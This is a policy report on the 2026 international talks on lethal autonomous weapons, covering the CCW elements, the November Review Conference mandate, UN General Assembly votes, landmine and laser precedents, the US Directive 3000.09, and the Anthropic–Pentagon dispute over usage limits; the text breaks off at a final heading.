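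The remaining requirement in the chair's summary is that the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood". He had explained the phrase on 3 September by saying that understanding itself is difficult to ensure. That is true, but this standard differs a good deal from the December one, under which states were to ensure through testing and training that people did understand the weapon's capabilities and limits. A clear manual could meet the September standard even if no operator had read it.

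The text also omits the review of modified weapons, which France and the United States both later listed among the subjects that needed more work. The omission is awkward because software changes far more often than a gun does, and an update might alter which objects a weapon attacks without any change to the hardware.

The December draft's section on accountability repeated the 2019 principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines. It also required states to operate autonomous weapons within a responsible chain of human command, suppress violations and have effective internal procedures for investigating incidents. In the September redraft, the chair cut one of these paragraphs to its essentials, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". France later said that how accountability would work in practice still needed discussion. Nothing in the public descriptions of the adopted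 text suggests that it settles who should be held responsible when a weapon that has passed its tests hits the wrong target.

### The last day and a half

On the afternoon of Thursday 3 September, the talks seemed nearly over. South Korea said the delegations had already reached their goal. Canada and France could accept the draft as it stood. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for continuing work and warned that further deletions would endanger the whole package. Russia described it as another step in the right direction that needed some fine-tuning, and the United States said the remaining work was largely a technical exercise in stating the law correctly.

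Delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday, but the report carries Friday's date because the chair proposed stopping the clock. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* also reported late-night differences with the two countries, and said that Washington had sought flexibility on the exercise of human judgement. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that three years' work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours".

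Austria made the same complaint more diplomatically the following week, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said that the outcome was well below Austria's expectations, that important paragraphs had been removed, and that a few delegations, which Austria did not name, had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

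The record supports the complaint on at least one point, because the four adjectives were still in the draft on Thursday. It may also support the complaint on a second point. On Friday, a few hours before the adoption, a statement by Türkiye was still interpreting a provision about mission parameters that a human had authorised in advance. A week later, France listed limits on a system's power to modify its mission parameters among the missing elements. Either the provision was removed on Friday night or so little of it was left that France no longer considered it adequate.

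The United States had a reasonable case for some of the editing. A text that presents good practice as law could mislead commanders, and because CCW parties have joined different treaties, a sentence that is accurate for Belgium may not be accurate for the United States. These are reasons to word a provision as a recommendation, but they do not explain why a recommendation to make weapons predictable had to be removed.

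### Old law in new words

Before the adoption, Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, stated how it interpreted the text. It said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not alter existing ones. In its interpretation, the word "must" reflected duties that a state already had under the treaties it had joined, which for Türkiye do not include Additional Protocol I. Türkiye also said that the references to control and human judgement set no new standard and did not require constant human control, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

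That statement is accurate about the text's legal force, since the elements are not binding. Most of their operative paragraphs repeat duties from IHL, sometimes in less detail than the ICRC's guidance. The ICRC had offered its two additions in August so that the text would "not merely restate the provisions of IHL". The ban on targeting people was rejected, and the restriction to military objectives by nature seems to have been rejected too.

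The description in paragraph 25 is a useful addition, though it is ambiguous. The American delegation said that such an agreement had "long eluded us", and without one any future negotiation would have had to begin by arguing about what its subject was. It also helps that Russia and the United States accepted that lawful use requires control and human judgement. Russia still holds that each state should decide what forms the control takes, and the agreed wording leaves it plenty of room to do so.

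A non-binding text can gain some legal weight over time, because courts and military lawyers may cite it as evidence of how governments understand the existing rules. Türkiye clearly wanted to prevent this, since it added that accepting the provisions did not mean recognising them as customary law. States that accepted the same paragraphs without such a reservation may find it harder to reject them later. This is a modest result for three years of work, but India's view that the elements make the 2019 principles more concrete is reasonable.

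### Who verifies a target that the machine has chosen

A harder test is whether the elements help a commander apply a rule that is difficult to apply to autonomous weapons. Sari chooses the duty to verify targets, one of the precautions in attack, and divides it into four tasks: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable that information is, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that was classified. He calls the last task individuation. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a civilian van.

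A person can complete all four tasks before launch only if a person, rather than the weapon, picks the target. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that can fly to an area without prior intelligence on where any radar is. It compares the signals it detects with a stored library of enemy systems, dives on a match and breaks off if the radar stops emitting. People have decided in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets and how close the match must be, but the Harpy gathers the information, assesses it and singles out the radar after launch.

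Sari therefore disagrees with the ICRC's view that only people may make legal determinations, and that they must make them by the time of activation. He replies that there is no particular object to classify yet at activation. If the ICRC were right on both points, no autonomous weapon could comply with the law. The ICRC does not accept that conclusion, since it wants to prohibit only some of these weapons and restrict the others.

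The ICRC has an answer in simple cases. If scouts have confirmed that every radar in a small area is hostile, the commander has in effect verified all of them, and it does not matter which one the munition selects. The two positions then lead to the same decision. They diverge as the area grows and the hours pass, because the commander's survey is no longer complete and the machine does some of the verification. Sari's description of what happens is more convincing on this point, although it does not show that machines verify targets well enough.

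He sees three ways to handle the tasks that remain after launch. The weapon can hand control back to a person, which is slow and may be impossible under jamming. It can weigh civilian harm against military advantage itself, but this is widely thought to be beyond current systems. Or its designers can program it to break off whenever it detects that civilians or their property might be harmed. The last option needs the least sophisticated software, but the weapon would abandon many attacks.

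The December draft included the phrase "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human", which could mean either that a human must be accountable for the assessment or that a human must carry it out. Sari asked the group to adopt the first meaning. After the adoption, the United States said that how existing rules apply to the use of these weapons still needed more elaboration, so the group does not appear to have resolved the ambiguity.

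His condition for delegating a verification task is that the operator can anticipate how the system will perform it and account afterwards for how it did. Suppose that a munition recognises 95 per cent of rocket launchers but mistakes 2 per cent of vans for them. In a district with five launchers and 500 vans, it would correctly identify about five launchers and mistake about ten vans for launchers. If the commander confined it to a corner with the same five launchers and only ten vans, the expected number of misidentified vans would fall to 0.2. She can make that choice only if the 2 per cent rate has been measured and holds where she plans to use the weapon, which is what predictability and reliability mean in practice.

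The final text preserves part of this condition indirectly, by prohibiting weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. It has no obvious substitute for traceability. If the munition hits a van and has kept no record of why it identified the van as a launcher, investigators will be unable to tell whether the commander gave it a task it could perform.

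## The November 2026 Review Conference and the routes around consensus

The expert group left open whether rules on autonomous weapons should be legally binding. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, postponed that decision. In the early hours of 21 November, the parties gave the group two more years to draft an instrument and recommend its legal status.

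### A week of closed meetings

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to open negotiations on rules against machines killing without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, had a similar plan that allowed two years to negotiate a binding protocol. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) describes two weaker proposals. Britain, Germany and France wanted to negotiate an instrument but leave its legal status open, while the United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding one. The ICRC and campaigners asked for binding rules within a year.

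The conference debated none of this on the first day because Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part. Without Russia's agreement, the conference could not adopt an agenda. Thöni halted the meeting before noon for informal consultations, and six hours later he was still looking for a solution. Russia's delegate promised "full, positive and constructive support". The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that campaigners suspected Moscow wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

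Russian objections forced the cancellation of several more formal meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), so much of the bargaining took place in private. The compromise emerged at 4:30 on Saturday morning, by the account in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", Thöni told reporters, and the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. (Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives the word as "develop".)

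The procedural dispute also kept the conference from examining how states are carrying out the whole convention, including its rules on mines and incendiary weapons, which is what a review conference is supposed to do. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted the omission at a time of growing civilian casualties. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 had already shown signs of trouble. Reaching Critical Will reported that it lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate because its president had accepted a shortened format as a condition of the nomination.

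### "Elaborate" an instrument

The expert group's previous mandate, for 2024 to 2026, was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Its new mandate is to elaborate the instrument itself within two years. According to A News, the group must also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. This is a larger task, since a finished instrument would have to fill gaps that a list of elements can leave.

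A UN mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a treaty. The Geneva mandate is less specific than that one because it calls only for an instrument, which could be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines.

An open mandate can still end in a treaty. In 2002 the CCW's parties told their experts to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, and a year later they adopted Protocol V, which binds every state that accepts it. This supports Nakamitsu's view that the path to a binding instrument is "still open; it's not closed". But the major military powers were willing to reach an agreement in 2002, whereas in 2026 several of them objected even to the verb "negotiate".

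The mandate leaves open which weapons the instrument should prohibit. Thöni said the work would clarify which weapons states could ban under humanitarian law and which they could only regulate. The conference also kept the consensus rule, so a single party can still block the result in 2028.

Nakamitsu and Thöni both called the outcome a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu added that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, since Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports Thöni's argument that the agreement showed diplomacy could still produce concrete results in a deeply divided world. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate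 would not resolve anything the experts had left open.

The outcome resembles the British, German and French proposal, but with Thöni's timetable and without the word "negotiate". The United States gave up three of the five years it had asked for and did not get a guarantee that the instrument would be non-binding. Supporters of a treaty lost more, because they had wanted the parties to commit to binding rules before drafting began. After the September 2025 talks, the British campaign group Article 36 had predicted that Russia, the United States or others would either veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument, and the second prediction was nearly right.

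There has been progress on paper, but the opponents have conceded almost nothing, since they can spend two years drafting and then refuse to make the draft binding, with no new rules in the meantime. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Campaigners cite such wars, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have spared few of these victims, because people still control most of the drones. The case for hurrying is about weapons that armies are only beginning to use.

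### Why some governments oppose a treaty

Russia, the United States and Israel all argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He also said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war.

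The last point resembles Arkin's case for machines that obey the law, and if it is right, a ban could lead to more deaths. A preventive ban also has to rely on guesses about technology that changes every year. But these arguments apply to a badly drafted ban, and they are weaker against a rule requiring armies to test such weapons and limit where they operate. Existing law does not specify how predictable a weapon has to be or how long it may search, and the ICRC argues that humanitarian law does not adequately address such risks.

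The United States prefers guidelines to a treaty. Officials could revise guidelines as the technology changed, whereas amending a treaty can take years, and guidelines could include technical detail that governments would never accept as law. Probably the best argument against a treaty is that it would be hard to verify, so law-abiding armies might restrain themselves while others cheated. But nobody can verify guidelines either, and a state that broke them would not be breaking the law.

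Israel has practical reasons to resist. It relies on air defences that have only seconds to respond to a rocket, and some of its enemies are armed groups that could not join a treaty and might not comply with one even if they could join. Requiring a person to approve every shot would leave Israeli towns less well protected. Hardly anyone wants to ban defences against incoming munitions, so negotiators could meet that concern by exempting them. An exemption would do less for Israel's arms industry, because it makes loitering munitions that search for their own targets.

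India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It has long argued that the CCW is the right forum because it balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns and includes the states that matter militarily. India has also warned against rules that would widen the technological gap between countries. Governments that arrived late to nuclear weapons remember that the Non-Proliferation Treaty divided the world into states allowed to have the bomb and everyone else. A treaty that let the leading states keep their autonomous weapons while stopping others from catching up would repeat that division. India's concern is a good reason to apply the same limits to every state rather than to have none.

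Türkiye made clear in its September statement that it is concerned about the legal effect of what it signs. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it can reasonably object if a new text indirectly imposes that protocol's rules on it. Türkiye also exports armed drones, so a rule on transfers could cost it business.

At the September meeting, China said it supported the continuous development of rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. A month later, it abstained in the General Assembly committee's vote on negotiations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

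China has supported a ban for years, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. Its papers for the Geneva talks describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as ones that are lethal, operate without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can evolve by learning beyond what people expect. A weapon would need all five features to count. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban based on this definition would not affect China's own programmes. The position lets China side with the majority in principle while the United States and Russia block agreement. It is unknown whether China would accept a stricter text if those two countries did, because it has not had to decide.

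### What consensus does to the bargaining

Because any CCW party can block a text, each government compares a proposal with what would happen if the talks failed. Suppose rules range in strictness from 0 (the law as it is) to 10 (a complete ban), and each government wants a result as close as possible to its ideal. If most governments want 8, a majority vote will produce something near 8. Under consensus, a government whose ideal is 2 will block anything above 4, because it would be further from that ideal than the present 0, and a government whose ideal is 0 will block any change.

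The September text looks much like the outcome of such bargaining, since most of it restates existing duties. Under the same model, a government content with current law loses nothing by delay, which is why Russia could spend the first day on observers.

A government has less reason to veto if the majority can make failure worse for it. Suppose the majority would respond to a veto by writing its own treaty outside the CCW, and that this treaty would put as much pressure on an objector as rules of strictness 3. Even the government whose ideal strictness is 0 would then do better to accept rules of strictness 2 inside the CCW. Much therefore depends on whether objectors believe the majority would write its own treaty.

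In *Lowest Common Denominator*, Geith (2026) examined why positions in the expert group had not converged. Researchers usually expect consensus rules to encourage mutual concessions, because no one gets an agreement if one side holds out. Geith tested this using a new dataset on the group's negotiations, supplemented by computer analysis of texts. Geith found that several great powers consistently opposed new regulation while most other parties wanted stricter rules, and that weaker states formed coalitions to increase their influence. According to Geith, this opposition and the coalitions together hindered the usual exchange of concessions.

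WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number of states ready to negotiate on the chair's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half the membership. By November, nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules.

Geith's finding that coalitions can hinder agreement is less obvious than the one about great powers. A likely explanation is that a position shared by 70 governments is hard to revise in late-night negotiations, when each change needs the support of partners who may be unavailable. Coalitions are still worthwhile for small states. Without them, Panama could hardly have kept its demands on the agenda against American opposition.

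The study appeared in February 2026, so the autumn's two agreements are a test of it. In November both sides made concessions on the timetable and the verb, so they were not completely deadlocked, but neither moved on whether the rules should be binding. That fits Geith's account fairly well, although governments' negotiating statements are partly tactical and may not show what they would finally accept.

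### The votes in New York

Supporters of regulation win easily in the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution. Its First Committee votes on a draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes on it some weeks later. The committee first approved a text on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023 (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*) and has approved one every year since. The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

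| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 (1 November) | 152–4–11 (22 December) | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 (5 November) | 166–3–15 (2 December) | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 (6 November) | 164–6–7 (1 December) | That the CCW finish the elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 (October) | Due in early December | Negotiations on an instrument |

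Small changes in the totals mean little, because they depend on which countries are present. Podar (2024) noted in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* that five countries not recorded in favour in the 2024 committee vote, including Botswana and Grenada, later voted yes in the full Assembly. If abstentions count as votes, the share in favour has stayed between 90 and 93 per cent in all seven ballots.

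Over the same period, the requests have become more ambitious, while about the same proportion of governments has supported them. In 2023 governments asked for little more than a report and a place on the next year's agenda. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) describes the next resolution, which set up the first UN talks on autonomous weapons open to every state. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) covers the one after that, which looked ahead to negotiations. In 2026 the committee called for those negotiations.

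The opposition has changed more. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, but in October 2026 it voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. The 163 states that voted yes far outnumbered the five that voted no, but those five include two of the countries furthest ahead in developing these weapons, and any of them that is a party to the CCW can block a protocol in Geneva by itself.

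The 163 votes do not oblige anyone to negotiate. The First Committee can only recommend a draft to the full Assembly, which had yet to vote on this one. The Assembly's disarmament resolutions do not bind states, and it cannot instruct the CCW, a separate treaty whose parties make their own decisions. Lawyers would also struggle to cite the vote as evidence of a customary ban, because a government that asks for negotiations on a new rule implies that the rule does not exist yet.

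Governments can vote for "an instrument" without promising to join a treaty. That helps explain why 163 of them supported the resolution while fewer than 100 pressed for binding rules in Geneva, although many of the 163 are not CCW parties and had no say there.

The UN General Assembly can start treaty negotiations by majority vote. It can also adopt a treaty that failed to win consensus elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, though the treaty binds only the states that have since joined it. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could take the same route in 2028 if the expert group produced a good text and a state blocked it. They would need that text first, so they have a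 reason to take the next two years in Geneva seriously.

### Blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

The CCW has banned a new weapon before armies used it widely. In October 1995 its parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. A Chinese company was already offering a portable blinding laser for sale that year, and the US Army had been developing laser weapons that could damage eyes. The Pentagon resisted a ban at first, then changed its policy shortly before the conference and cancelled its main programme for such weapons.

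The ban succeeded partly because it was narrow. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind, but not the range-finders and target designators that armies depended on, even if these sometimes damage a person's sight. Armies therefore gave up only a weapon of doubtful value. They also had reason to fear that an enemy would use blinding lasers on their own soldiers.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be the closest equivalent to the protocol on blinding lasers. The ICRC observes that armies mostly use autonomy against objects, which suggests that they could still give up these weapons without losing much. But a laser built to blind has a distinctive purpose and beam, whereas a drone that attacks trucks might need only new software to attack people. Armies also have a stronger military reason to keep this option than they had with lasers, because jamming makes autonomy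 more valuable every year. The laser protocol shows that consensus can work when the leading powers decide they can do without a weapon, but it doesn't show how to persuade them.

In May 1996 the CCW's parties, who decide by consensus, tightened the rules on anti-personnel landmines but did not ban them, because the major powers were unwilling. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a complete ban. They wrote the treaty at a conference in Oslo that could decide by a two-thirds vote, so the United States could not force them to include an exception for the mines defending South Korea. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel did not.

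The treaty still changed a good deal. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and open trade in them almost stopped. The United States never joined, but it had stopped making the mines by the end of the 1990s. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013. Not all of this decline was due to the treaty, because some wars ended and donors paid for clearance.

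War has also eroded these gains. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, and in 2024 the United States agreed to send mines to the Ukrainian army. Casualties rose above 6,000 that year. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, then left the treaty.

The cluster munition ban came about in almost the same way. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of the bombs don't explode until a farmer or child finds them. When the CCW's review conference of November 2006 could not agree to negotiate a ban, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. They adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Most of the countries outside the landmine treaty also stayed out of this one, including the United States, which began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023.

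States other than the major powers can also use a veto. In 2011 the United States supported a CCW protocol that would have restricted some cluster munitions and allowed others. About 50 states rejected it because it would have given new legitimacy to weapons that the Dublin treaty had banned. If the expert group offers a weak protocol on autonomous weapons in 2028, supporters of strong rules will also have to choose whether to accept or block it. Accepting it would commit Russia and the United States to some limits, but it might give every other government an excuse to go no further.

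### A treaty without the main producers

The mandate makes it harder to start a separate process, as Canada and Norway did. Both could argue that the CCW had done too little or had failed to act. If a government tries the same in 2027, opponents will answer that the experts are already drafting an instrument. Russia has called discussion in other forums "counterproductive", and Britain says the CCW is "uniquely suited" to the subject. Many governments that want a treaty would probably prefer to wait until 2028, especially those that depend on the United States for their defence.

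If they did go ahead, the treaty would not directly restrain the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons. Russia would stay out, and Ukraine very likely would too, since it could hardly give up autonomous drones while Russia used them. The Los Angeles Times notes that activists blame Russia and the United States in particular for resisting stronger language. Both countries would remain free to develop these weapons.

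The treaty would still bind its members, who could refuse to buy anti-personnel autonomous weapons or sell them to anyone else. That would leave militias and smaller armies with fewer suppliers. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build some autonomous weapons. Export limits would not stop people building drones from commercial parts, but they could make accurate recognition software harder to get. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could also cover police and border guards, who have received little attention in the Geneva talks.

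Supporters also expect a treaty to create a stigma that influences even governments outside it, as the landmine ban seems to have discouraged American landmine production.

Stigma is likely to be weaker here than it was for landmines. Anyone who digs up a mine can see what it is, but a weapon's autonomy is much harder to prove, so a government can deny having used it. Landmine campaigners could also measure success by counting the mines that treaty members destroyed, but deleting a targeting program proves little because an engineer can restore it from a copy.

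A separate treaty would therefore do the most good if its members agreed to keep and share targeting logs, because other governments would then find it harder to explain why they kept none. The treaty would not protect a town in range of Russian drones unless Russia consented to the rules or changed its view of what it gains from using the weapons. Neither the General Assembly nor a conference of willing states can bring about either.

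## National policies and voluntary pledges on military AI

While the Geneva talks continue, the most specific limits on autonomous weapons are the ones governments set for their own forces. The United States opposes a binding treaty but has had a written policy since 2012. That policy goes further on testing and approval than the text agreed in Geneva. Other governments have mostly made general promises to their own publics or to one another.

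### The American directive

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the text grew from 15 pages to 24 but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" after activation with no further action by an operator. Selecting a target includes identifying it, as Sari wanted in the Geneva text. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class of targets, such as one model of tank. The chair of the Geneva talks made nearly the same distinction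 in September 2026.

The directive requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate the weapon. Contrary to common belief, it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. According to a 2018 American government paper, the appropriate level can vary between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. A commander can therefore exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to launch a munition that then finds its own target.

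The directive's main safeguard is senior review. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second approval is required before troops receive the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. At this second review, the officials check, among other things, the results of realistic tests against an enemy trying to defeat the weapon, and whether trained operators can understand it and switch it off. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or ask for further instructions.

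Many weapons are exempt, as these examples show.

| Weapon | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a tank its pilot has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles while an operator supervises | Autonomous, defensive, against objects | No |
| System that jams enemy equipment without an operator | Autonomous, non-lethal, against objects | No |
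| Munition that searches an area for any enemy radar | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Sentry gun that selects and shoots people | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

The exemptions for defensive weapons cover only attacks on objects, so a sentry gun that targets people has to go through the full review. It can pass that review, but the ICRC's proposed ban would prohibit it.

The directive requires a new review when an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, a requirement the Geneva text omits. It also requires AI in weapons to be traceable and reliable, two of the four adjectives dropped from the Geneva text in its final days. The directive sets no maximum error rate, requiring only that failures be reduced to "acceptable levels", and the officials decide what those levels are.

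The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls this a loophole. The Pentagon could fairly reply that a slow review might lead to soldiers' deaths in a war, but war is also when the temptation to deploy an untested weapon is greatest. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

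Outsiders know very little about how the review works, and there is no public record of a weapon that failed it. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. That may mean the armed forces had proposed few such weapons. Four years later the department refused to discuss the review of any particular system, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

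Like the Geneva definition, the directive leaves out targeting software that is not itself a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition to any software that can select and engage targets by commanding weapons. This would be easier in Pentagon policy than in a treaty, because the department already knows which programs it has bought. The broader definition would still not cover a program like Maven as long as an officer approves each strike. CSIS wants the change partly to help the United States adopt autonomy faster, so it would not necessarily lead to tighter limits.

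### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as the latest. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year after that. In early December, the 2023 version was still the latest one available to the public, although the Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it. The law requires the defense secretary to tell the defense committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but does not require the secretary to tell the public.

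The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives some idea of what to expect from the Pentagon's planned revision of its autonomous weapons policy. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid use of AI and to ensure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was more concerned, and asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He warned that weaker reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, in a passage quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

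Horowitz may be right about the memorandum, and Gallego may also be right about the danger, because the safeguards are in the directive's details. A revision could keep the phrase about human judgement but shorten the tests that put it into practice.

Congress could prevent this by putting the review into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence act that would do so. The draft would also set up a central register of failures and near misses, and require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. Investigators would need those records to establish who or what selected a target. But the House version leaves much more to the Pentagon, and the final act was still under negotiation in early December. The Senate draft also relies on the Pentagon office that tests new weapons to make sure autonomous weapons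 work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two thirds.

### Anthropic's attempt to set its own limits

A supplier can also restrict how a military uses its products. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks, but Anthropic prohibited its use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions.

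The company's argument about weapons mainly concerned reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to control them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with personal data the government could legally buy.

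The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was already illegal, or in weapons without human involvement. It objected to letting a company decide which lawful missions its software could support. This objection is serious because voters can remove a government that uses weapons badly but have no say over a company's terms of service. A commander also needs to know before an operation that the software will work.

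Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly arguing about different things. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the directive's definitions became part of the dispute. The directive permits fully autonomous weapons that pass senior review, so "any lawful use" could include them. Anthropic was therefore asking for a stricter rule than the government's own, even if the Pentagon had no plans to use Claude in such weapons.

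In late February the Pentagon announced that it would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets it exclude a company from defence contracts. Liang calls the government's actions against the company unprecedented. One of the two laws the Pentagon relied on describes such a risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. The government argued that a company that can influence a model after delivery could interfere with military operations.

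According to Financial Express's *What is Autowarcom?*, a federal judge in California ruled in August that the administration had illegally retaliated against Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of the company as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations under separate laws. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the September ruling was still in force in mid-November.

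Whether a supplier can influence its product is a separate question from whether it may refuse certain uses. A company that could disable a model during a war would endanger its own country's soldiers, but a contract clause barring certain uses does not give it that power, and the Pentagon could deal with the danger by controlling all updates itself. The government can answer that whoever trains a model may also shape what it refuses to do, and that the buyer might discover this only during a mission.

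The June memorandum settles the matter in the government's favour for future contracts. No company may have the capability to disable a military AI system or prevent its use, or to alter it significantly without the government's approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could not withdraw a model even over safety concerns about how the military was using it.

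Other suppliers have been more accommodating. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time of the designation. It published a clause that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not clearly require human control, the clause may prohibit very little. However, OpenAI also said it would supply its models only through the cloud, which would make them harder to build into a drone.

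A supplier's limits on how its AI is used therefore last only as long as the buyer needs that supplier. They are also a poor substitute for public rules because the company can drop them at any time and may be unable to see what a customer does on a classified network.

### A command for autonomous warfare

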